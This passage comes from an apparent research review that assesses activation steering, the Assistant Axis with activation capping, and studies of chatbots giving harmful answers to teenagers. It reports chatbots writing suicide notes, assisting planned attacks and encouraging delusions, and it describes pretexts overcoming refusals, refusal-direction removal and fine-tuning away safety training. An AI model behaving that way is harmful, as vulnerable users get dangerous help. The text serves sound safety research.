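| Ordinary fine-tuning | higher | 93% | – |
| Steering during generation | about 20 | 37% | much lower |
| Preventative steering | about 20 | 79% | almost unchanged |

Both methods stopped the extra hallucination, but steering during generation lowered the model's accuracy on what it had just learned by 56 percentage points, compared with 14 for preventative steering. This is probably because a vector that discourages unsupported claims also discourages recently learned ones, and the weights cannot adapt during generation. On this evidence, it is better to apply the vector during training, at least when a developer knows in advance which trait the data will encourage.

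Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on clean medical data, which does not encourage any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, again with little effect on general knowledge. This agrees with the arithmetic above. If training on the data alone would cause no movement and the program adds 2 units, training has to move the weights 2 units the other way to compensate.

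However, general knowledge is a narrow test of side effects. Tang and colleagues repeated preventative steering on three models and measured how often the models answered harmful requests. They applied the steering vector at one layer while fine-tuning on data that encouraged hallucination.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, no steering | 61.0% | 72.3% | 91.2% |
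| Harmful requests answered, strongest steering | 22.0% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Hallucination, strongest steering | 94.6% | 77.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector barely reduced hallucination in Llama, but it had the unintended effect of making the model refuse far more harmful requests. Much of this increase probably restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened. The sycophancy vector's effect on safety depended on the benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, one benchmark showed no change in harmful answers and another showed a small improvement, but on a third the share of unsafe prompts the model complied with rose from 42% to 59%. These side effects did not show up in scores for general knowledge and coherence. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

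Tang and colleagues' steering had only a weak effect on hallucination, while Chen and Arditi brought it back to normal. Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, and their data taught true facts. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, which may have been too little to counteract data that explicitly encouraged hallucination.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors during generation, which reduced both traits to below 6% in all three models. But they did this in the original models, where the traits started at only 4% to 34%, so the figures can't show which method is stronger. The text usually stayed coherent, but in Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength reduced the coherence score to 40%.

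### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait beforehand. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a direction that measures how far a chatbot has moved from its usual manner, whatever it has moved toward. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all trained to act as assistants.

They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. Another model judged whether the answers were in character. For every character, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of suitable answers. When they analysed how these averages differed, the largest source of variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers lay close to the consultants' end. This led to the definition

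Assistant Axis = average state in ordinary answers − average state over the fully played characters

Lu and colleagues then had the models talk with advanced chatbots that simulated users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. When the models helped with coding and writing, their hidden states stayed in their usual range on the axis. The states moved far from that range when a user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed the model about whether it was conscious. All three models drifted this way, with three different chatbots playing the user.

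Coding may not be as safe as this suggests. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions with tools and found that some drifted substantially. Shortening the earlier text did not reliably reset them, but one reminder of the assistant role largely restored the intended manner. This resembles the effect of repeating the prompt in the single-head model. The reminder helped less with following formatting rules, and an unrelated message of the same structure worked equally well for that.

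The cause of the drift matters for Johnson and Huo's theory because, in their single-head model, undesirable output makes further undesirable output more likely. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer would lie on the axis. They concluded that this message matters more than the model's previous position. A regression that included both would have been more convincing, because the messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other. One of their examples also counts against a permanent lock-in. Qwen, prompted to play a broker of illegal financial information, answered several unethical requests. After a few ordinary questions about investing, its hidden states returned to the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

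Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the model's usual manner was linked to harmful answers. They had the models play a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. States near the assistant's end very rarely led to harm. Distance from the assistant did not fully determine harm, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both lie about equally far from the assistant.

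### What limiting the projection did

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues kept the projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a minimum, a method they call activation capping. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which is close to the average for ordinary answers. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the later half of the network.

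The main test used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Prompts of this kind had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time in the three models, compared with at most 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

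This is a much better tradeoff than subtracting a persona vector at every token, and it is strong evidence that changing hidden states during generation can change what a model writes. The protection is still far from complete, since a model that gives harmful answers to 80% of such prompts would still give them to 32% after a 60% reduction. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing results on these same prompts and benchmarks, so results on new prompts might be somewhat worse.

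They also replayed whole conversations, and these tests come closest of all the experiments to preventing an output transition. Without capping, Qwen began one conversation by hedging about its consciousness and ended it by encouraging the user's delusions, even though the user had mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama went from cautious replies to endorsing a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping from the start, Qwen kept hedging and Llama suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

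These are individual examples, and the replays used the same user messages as the original conversations. A real user would have reacted to the different answers, perhaps by calming down or pushing harder. A better test would let the simulated users respond freely to capped and uncapped models in hundreds of conversations and record when each model first gave a harmful answer.

A minimum that suits one language can also be wrong for another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The other axes' cosine with the English one ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the average state of ordinary answers lay below the English minimum. Capping at the English minimum would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, and it would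 move them furthest in languages with little text on the web.

The English axis was still useful in other languages. Yoo and colleagues tested a role-play prompt with harmful requests in nine languages and steered toward the assistant by adding a multiple of the axis. Across the languages, the share of clearly harmful answers fell from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting, and the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. A developer may therefore be able to reuse the English axis but would have to set the minimum again for each language.

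### How the axis differs from Johnson and Huo's measure

Johnson and Huo's measure C·(D − B) and the projection on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis are both dot products of an average hidden state with the difference between two other averages. A high value indicates undesirable content in the first measure but normal behaviour in the second.

The directions represent different things. B and D come from a dozen sample phrases on one subject, so D − B for the flat Earth is of little use in a conversation about self-harm. The Assistant Axis comes from hundreds of characters and applies to any subject, but it measures how a model speaks, not whether its statements are true. A model could stay in its assistant role and still say that the Earth is flat. A developer worried about false medical claims would need something closer to D − B, while the Assistant Axis seems better suited to conversations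 in which the model becomes a user's confidant or accomplice.

Johnson and Huo's measure also has a natural threshold at zero. The Assistant Axis has none, so Lu and colleagues had to find a minimum by trial. However, Lu and colleagues changed the hidden states and compared the answers, whereas Johnson and Huo used their measure only to observe. An obvious next experiment is to limit C·(D − B) in GPT-2 while it answers questions about the flat Earth, then compare the result with limits on random directions.

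Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction, the refusal direction, from a model's hidden states can largely stop it from refusing harmful requests. In May 2026, Johnson and Huo compared a direction of this kind with D − B in the penultimate layer of Pythia-12B. The cosine was 0.04 for the question about the capital of France and between 0.38 and 0.65 for the flat Earth, vaccines and hurting people. They concluded that D − B is not a rediscovery of the refusal direction.

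The cosines of 0.38 and 0.65 support that conclusion, but they also show considerable overlap. They correspond to angles of about 68 and 49 degrees, while two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The meaning of a refusal direction in Pythia is also unclear, because its developers never trained it to refuse. Researchers usually compute this direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so in Pythia it may represent harmful subject matter. That would explain some of the overlap with D − B on harmful topics.

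A low cosine also would not show that steering along D − B leaves refusals unchanged. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward many behaviours affected refusal. Directions closer to the refusal direction did not affect refusal more. Later layers transform the added vector, so two vectors that point in different directions in a middle layer can still have similar effects on the text. For example, in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge had low cosines with a vector targeting sycophancy, yet they reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that vector in one model and 98% as much in another.

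### Prompts are hard to beat

A developer could just tell the model how to behave, so steering is only worth the trouble if it works better than a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models. The task was to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 separately for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

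| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector learned by training | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

The method in the fourth row produces most steering vectors, including persona vectors and D − B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without labelled examples to break hidden states down into many directions. Both methods did poorly, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept. As the strength rose, the answers became less relevant to the instruction.

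The same benchmark also tested detection, scoring each method by how often it ranked a text containing the concept above a text without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The difference between averages scored 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 scored by a chatbot asked to judge the texts. The vector was therefore among the best detectors, even though it controlled output poorly. So even a perfect score for Johnson and Huo's monitor would be little evidence of what happens when someone steers with D − B.

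AxBench is a demanding test of adding a topic, but safety usually requires suppressing something. It also favours prompts because its answers had at most 128 tokens. In the single-head model, a prompt's share of attention shrinks as the answer grows, while a program can add a steering vector at full strength at every token. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models stopped playing a character set by the prompt within a few turns, apparently because they attended less to the prompt. A comparison over 50 turns might give a different result. A user can also argue against an instruction in a prompt, but cannot remove a vector that the program adds.

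Newer steering methods have closed much of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if labelled examples are used to help choose the directions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that still performs worse than prompting on AxBench but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in three models.

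Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, give a plausible reason for the original gap. They measured how an instruction changes the hidden states and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method learns how much to add from the hidden state itself:

h ← h + α max(0, h·w + b) v

w and b are learned so that the resulting hidden states resemble those that a successful prompt produces. If h·w + b is negative, the program adds nothing. They report that the method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and in controlling character traits.

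Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, are less optimistic because they also measured side effects. They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, checking language quality, general ability and safety as well as the intended effect. Some steering methods, including one of Heyman and Vandeputte's, had a stronger effect than the prompt, but all of these also had more side effects. Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects, which tended to be worse when users wrote in languages other than English. For most purposes, then, a good prompt is the better first choice, and steering is worth considering when the prompt fails or when the conversation is long enough to weaken the prompt's effect.

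### When steering works backwards

A steering vector that reduces a trait on average may increase it for some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found such reversals in many of their datasets, sometimes for almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports reversals in 29% to 43% of all samples, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. The average effect over all datasets was still in the intended direction, but on the six datasets that were hardest to steer, the average effect was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

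Steering can raise the desired answer's average score while making the undesirable answer more likely for many inputs. For example, if steering raises the desired answer's score by 1 for 65% of inputs and lowers it by 1 for the other 35%, the average change is +0.3.

These studies measured the gap between the scores of two possible answers, and a small shift in the wrong direction may not change the text, so the figures overstate how often a user would see a worse answer. They are still much too high for a developer to assume that a vector that works well on average is safe for an individual conversation.

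The examples cause part of the problem. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Tan and colleagues' vectors partly picked up irrelevant features, such as whether the desired option was labelled A or B. Such vectors also worked best when the model already tended toward the desired behaviour, which is when developers need them least. The 2025 study offers a check that subtracts the two hidden states in each pair of desirable and undesirable examples. If these differences point in similar directions, steering along their average is more likely to work. Johnson and Huo's six phrases on each side are a very small sample for this check, but reversals are another reason to run it before steering with D − B.

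Steering sometimes fails because the model does not represent the concept for a given prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 30% to 90% of failures to prompts whose hidden states project negatively onto the steering direction, and interprets these failures as gaps in what the model knows. If that is right, adding more of the vector will not help much.

### Effects on other behaviour

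Ong and colleagues carried out the most systematic study of side effects. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise, expressing uncertainty and refusing, and steered three models, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, toward about 50 of these behaviours. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Steering toward one behaviour significantly changed between 33% and 50% of the others. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, whatever its purpose. A developer who steers toward caution, for example, may also get longer explanations, and should check what the extra sentences contain.

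The side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model express more uncertainty, but steering toward expressing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. They correctly predicted whether the larger side effects would be increases or decreases in 68% to 78% of cases. These predictions can help decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace testing.

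*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfered with each other when several steering vectors were added at once, and concluded that the vectors can't be adjusted independently. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy, hallucination and malice together can't assume that three vectors that are safe individually will be safe in combination.

### Steering only when needed

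Most conversations never become harmful, so steering all of them causes side effects for little benefit. Conditional methods add the vector only when the hidden state suggests a need:

h ← h + gαv

where g is 1 if the program decides to steer and 0 otherwise. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) makes this decision from the hidden states for the input, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength according to signs of harmfulness and refusal, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes. That paper's own method tries up to five strengths and picks the smallest one that changes the response enough.

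*GAPS* (2026) applies the same idea to individual entries of the hidden state. It compares how likely each entry's current value is in undesirable text and in desirable text, then changes only the entries whose values are more likely in undesirable text. This should reduce side effects, since the unchanged entries may carry information about grammar or the subject of the question.

Activation capping is also conditional, because it changes the hidden state only when the projection falls below the minimum. This probably helps explain why Lu and colleagues saw so little loss of ability. Capping also needs no separate detector, since the projection determines both when to intervene and by how much. But this means that if a harmful answer keeps a high projection on the Assistant Axis, capping will neither detect it nor change it.

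When a program decides token by token whether to steer, it doesn't yet have the next token's probabilities. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) points out that these exist only after the model has finished all its layers, including the one where the program would steer. To act when B and D are nearly tied, as in gap cooling, the program must therefore use the previous token's scores or run the later layers a second time.

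The previous token's scores may be enough to decide when to steer if the lead shrinks gradually. In the worked example, B led D by only 0.009 at the third token, so a program with a threshold of 0.02 could start steering at the fourth, just in time to prevent D. With the toy vectors from the beginning, B led by 0.11 at the first token and D won at the second, so the same program would act one token too late. A forecast such as n* could give earlier warning if it is accurate for the model.

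## What deployed chatbots and chat logs show

Outsiders cannot read or change the hidden states of commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can only study the text, either by posing as users or by collecting real users' conversations. Johnson and Huo cite studies of both kinds as evidence that their mechanism also operates in the largest models.

### Sixty prompts, twenty times each

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. The Center is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules for online platforms. Its researchers opened accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds, one depressed, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about drugs and alcohol, and wrote 20 prompts for each. ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within 2 minutes and wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes.

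These times don't measure n* or show that the chatbot gradually became more dangerous, because the researchers decided what to ask and when. ChatGPT might have written the notes in the second minute if they had asked then. When it refused, they claimed that the request was for a friend or a presentation, and ChatGPT then often complied.

In a larger test, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 1. They labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) met this definition. Each prompt was sent on its own, so the test does not show whether the model's behaviour changes during a conversation.

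The API was given each of the 60 prompts 20 times. It gave at least one harmful answer to 36 of them and none to the other 24. Of the 720 answers to those 36 prompts, 638 (89%) were harmful. If every answer had had the same 53% chance of being harmful, the chance of a given prompt getting no harmful answers in 20 attempts would have been less than one in a million. So the outcome depended mostly on the prompt and only a little on the randomness of sampling. This agrees with Huo and Johnson's argument that chance is not the general cause, and extends it to a large model with safety training. It would also fit any other theory in which the prompt largely determines the answer.

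In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts led to harmful answers, compared with 36 through the API, even though each prompt was tried 20 times through the API. The difference could come from the earlier conversation, the researchers' excuses or the app's hidden instructions. Sending the same prompt with and without the earlier conversation would separate its effect from the other two.

Johnson and Huo list four features of the study that they say match their formula. Harm rates differed by subject (44% for self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders), small excuses overcame refusals, the severity increased, and repeated prompts gave mixed results. Most theories of chatbot behaviour would predict the differences between subjects, the effect of excuses and the mixed results, and the severity depended on the researchers' questions.

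They also calculated A·D − A·B in Pythia-12B for eight of the study's prompts and reported the correct sign for all eight (p = 0.004). But these prompts came from the case studies of harmful answers, so a formula that always favoured D would also have scored eight out of eight. The 24 prompts that never produced a harmful answer through the API would make a better test, because the formula should favour B for those. Even that test would use one model's vectors to predict another model's answers.

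The Center later repeated its test on GPT-5, for which OpenAI had announced a new approach to answering prompts called safe completions. According to slides by Kaun (2026), 53% of GPT-5's answers were harmful, compared with 43% for "GPT-4". If that means GPT-4o, the Center's two results for the same model differ by ten percentage points, as much as the two models do. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, though it gives no sign of an improvement. (The slides also give 43% for *Fake Friend* itself, which contradicts the report's count of 638 out of 1,200.)

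### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

The Center compared ten chatbots with CNN's help and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to the security association ASIS International, their prompts hinted at the user's motives, for example with racist remarks or incel terminology. The conversations escalated in four stages and produced 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot if the researchers divided them equally.

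Eight of the ten chatbots assisted the user in more than half of their answers. Perplexity did so in 100%, Meta AI in 97% and Claude in 31%. CNN's figure for Character.AI was 83.3%, according to Futurism's *Character.AI Still Hasn't Fixed Its School Shooter Problem We Identified in 2024*. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers, so at least 7% of its answers must have both discouraged and assisted the user.

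Gizmodo criticised the study's limited scope and statistical rigour. With 72 answers per chatbot, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 31% and 100%, but it could explain smaller gaps. HuffPost Greece, in *Έρευνα*, reports refusal rates of 68% for Claude and 54% for Snapchat's My AI. Two equally cautious chatbots would differ by at least 14 percentage points about 9% of the time, and more often if answers within a scenario tend to be similar.

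The study also shows that D is hard to define. A list of shops that sell hunting rifles is ordinary information, and it becomes undesirable only because the user has hinted at an attack. The same text can therefore belong to B in one conversation and D in another. Sample phrases such as "The Earth is flat" are wrong in any conversation, but a monitor for violent plans would need phrases that include the user's apparent intention, because otherwise it would either flag every hunter who asks for such a list or miss the attacker.

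An overall rate also doesn't show when a chatbot's behaviour changed. In one conversation, after four user messages, DeepSeek gave advice on long-range rifles for use against a named politician and told the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" A chatbot that answers every question about shops and maps would also score high, without changing its behaviour. To show that the escalation mattered, researchers would also have to ask the last question by itself.

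### Which safeguard made the difference?

Kaun's slides describe Claude's result as proof that guardrails are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. The first claim is reasonable, although Claude still helped in almost a third of its answers. But the result does not show which guardrail worked, because the ten products differ in their models, training, hidden instructions, filters and access to web search, and the study did not vary any of them separately.

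Whether a chatbot refuses a request may depend on more than its underlying model. Snapchat's My AI, which Gizmodo calls a wrapper around ChatGPT, refused most requests, while ChatGPT assisted with most. If both used the same version of the model, the difference must come from what Snapchat or OpenAI added around it, but they may have used different versions.

Different safeguards can produce refusals that look the same from the outside. The model may have learned to refuse, or it may be following a hidden instruction. A separate classifier may have replaced the answer. A probe may have detected harmful content in the hidden states, or a steering vector may have changed them. The Center's tests therefore can't show whether any of the ten companies changes embedding geometry while its chatbot generates text. A company could find out what each safeguard contributes by switching off one at a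 time in a test version.

In two cases, safeguards at least partly detected a problem, but the action that followed was too weak. In *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT marked a question about burning oneself as a possible violation of its content policy but answered it a few minutes later, which suggests that a check on the prompt detected the problem without preventing the answer. In a much more serious case, OpenAI staff flagged a user for possible violence. According to Kaun, the company banned the account but did not alert the police, and months later the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

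### Long conversations

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) comes closer to observing an output transition. Its testers found that chatbots often gave appropriate, apparently scripted answers to clear mental health prompts in short exchanges. In longer conversations, more like those of real teenagers, performance "degraded dramatically". The chatbots missed scattered signs of distress and became distracted.

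OpenAI acknowledged the same problem in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. This is valuable evidence because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside tester. But it doesn't identify the cause, which could be the prompt's shrinking share of attention or safety training that contained too few long conversations.

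The remedies companies announced mostly concerned the product and its behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) reports that, in the same month, OpenAI described changes to make ChatGPT more empathetic, refer users to crisis lines and pass threats of physical harm to human reviewers. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Stopping a conversation prevents any later transition in it, but also removes everything else the user wanted from the chatbot.

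### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected logs of real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many belonged to a support group, and some had been the subjects of news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o.

The researchers defined 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model decided which codes applied to each message. In a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, this is 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters.

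More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged the thoughts in 33.3%. The researchers checked all the messages marked as containing violent or suicidal thoughts by hand and found that only 82 of the 133 that Gemini had marked as violent thoughts really contained them.

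These logs show that chatbots have had long, harmful conversations with real people. They can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who had suffered harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The researchers also didn't compare these people with similar users who talked to a chatbot just as much and came to no harm, so a pattern in the logs, such as frequent flattery, may be equally common in those users' conversations.

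### Johnson and Huo's reanalysis

Johnson and Huo used the same logs to test a prediction about conversations. They estimated how the odds of a chatbot message being undesirable depended on what came before it, using 207,443 chatbot messages with at least one earlier message. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double, as when a probability rises from 20% to 33%.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
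|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

The first result fits the formula. In the earlier worked example, a D in the prompt reduces B's lead about eight times as much as a B does, so a larger share of D should make further undesirable output more likely. Johnson and Huo also argue that the order of the three odds ratios rules out every other explanation they consider, including fatigue in long conversations, the influence of the latest message and persistent topics.

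That argument relies on the order of the three odds ratios, which can't rule anything out unless their units are comparable. An odds ratio describes the effect of raising a predictor by one unit. If the unit for the first row is the whole range from 0% to 100%, an increase of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by only 1.17, far less than an undesirable message from the user does. An odds ratio of 1.04 would be negligible for a doubling in length, but if it applied to each additional message, 50 messages would multiply the odds by almost six.

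A persistent topic could also produce the same order. Suppose half of all conversations are about a user's delusion, and the chatbot writes something undesirable in 60% of its messages in those conversations and 10% in the others. No message influences any later one. If six of the first ten messages are undesirable, the conversation is almost certainly about a delusion, so the next message has a 60% chance of being undesirable. If only one of the ten is undesirable, the chance is about 10%. The latest message alone is a much weaker predictor, since the chance is 53% after an undesirable message and 25% after any other. The share of earlier content therefore predicts best because it indicates which kind of conversation this is.

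Johnson and Huo grouped the data by participant when they estimated the uncertainty. This widens the intervals to allow for similar messages from the same person, but the odds ratios still reflect differences between people. A user who returns to the same delusion every day would still contribute to the first row, regardless of how the chatbot's earlier messages had affected the model.

The labels can also make undesirable content look more persistent than it is. Gemini labelled both the predictors and the outcome, and it read each message together with the three before it. If it mistook a user's science fiction story for a delusion, it would probably make the same mistake for many messages in a row. Undesirable content would then appear to lead to more undesirable content in the regression, even if the conversation was harmless. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that they tested a behavioural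 consequence of their theory, not the geometry. They also checked a subset with separate sentence-level labels, which is the right remedy if the subset is large enough.

The better test compares each conversation with shuffled versions of itself, which removes stable differences between users and conversations. The correlation between an undesirable message and the next one was 0.09 in the original order and averaged −0.07 after shuffling. The difference is 37 standard deviations, so chance ordering is very unlikely to explain it. But the effect is small, equivalent to roughly a 16 percentage point difference in the chance that the next message is undesirable. A change of subject halfway through a conversation could also cause it.

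A correlation of 0.09 is also far from the permanent lock-in of the single-head model. If a chatbot sent seven desirable messages followed by seven undesirable ones, the correlation would be close to 1. In the logs, chatbots switch back and forth between the two kinds of message, with some tendency to repeat the previous kind. Random sampling and new user messages could both cause this switching, so the result doesn't refute the formula, but it supports only a weak form of persistence.

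The absence of a length effect is even harder to reconcile with a delayed transition. By the formula, a conversation that has gone well for 50 messages should be closer to a transition than one that has gone well for five. Johnson and Huo present this absence as support for their theory, but it would be so only if the user's messages restored B's lead, or if most of these conversations were not in the delayed regime.

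Length might still matter indirectly. If long conversations accumulate undesirable content and this content leads to more, an analysis that holds the share of undesirable content constant will miss that part of length's effect. Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest predicted that more than twice as many messages would follow, and they suggest that safeguards may degrade over many turns. They caution that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

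Johnson and Huo emphasise that they published their formula in April 2025, eleven months before the logs appeared, so they could not have fitted it to the logs. But they chose which codes counted as undesirable, which predictors to include and how to measure them after the data were public, and these choices could have affected the test's result. A prediction that fixed these choices in advance, for logs from a different group of users, would be more convincing.

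### Models that run offline on phones

Johnson and Huo, arguing for their monitor on phones, write that more than half of the world's population carries devices that can run a language model offline. A company can't correct a faulty model on a disconnected phone, so any weakness in the weights lasts as long as the model is in use.

The concern is legitimate, but the size of the problem is uncertain. People who own a phone capable of running a model may not run one. The paper also reports that 66% of American physicians use AI at work and 12.5% of young adults use it as their main source of mental health guidance, but these figures cover AI in general, not just models run on phones. A phone that reconnects can download a better model, so the weakness lasts only until the owner installs an update.

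A chatbot running offline has no access to safeguards on the company's servers, but it keeps the safety training in its weights. The app can also include a small classifier, a rule that hides text before a reset token, or a limit on the projection of hidden states. Like the proposed monitor, all of these can run without a connection. The offline case is therefore a good argument for safeguards on the device, but it doesn't show that the formula works better than the alternatives.

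The phone has fewer options after a warning, since it can't pass the conversation to a human reviewer or a larger model. It can still display a crisis line's number, but Moore and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because many of their participants went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot.

Someone who downloads a model's weights to use offline can run them in a program without the monitor. Removing safety training takes more effort, but Qi and colleagues undid most of it in Llama-2 with only 100 harmful examples. A monitor would mainly protect people who want protection, such as a doctor who doesn't notice that an answer has become wrong, and would do little against someone looking for harmful advice.

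Johnson and Huo add that more powerful phones will not solve the problem, because GPT-4o also gave harmful answers. The closest available comparison is the Center's API test, which used the model without the ChatGPT app. The model gave harmful answers to fewer prompts through the API than in the app, so losing the app's features did not obviously make it more dangerous. But it still ran on OpenAI's servers, where other safeguards may have been active. A direct test would run a current, safety-trained phone model offline through many long conversations, with and without each of these local safeguards.
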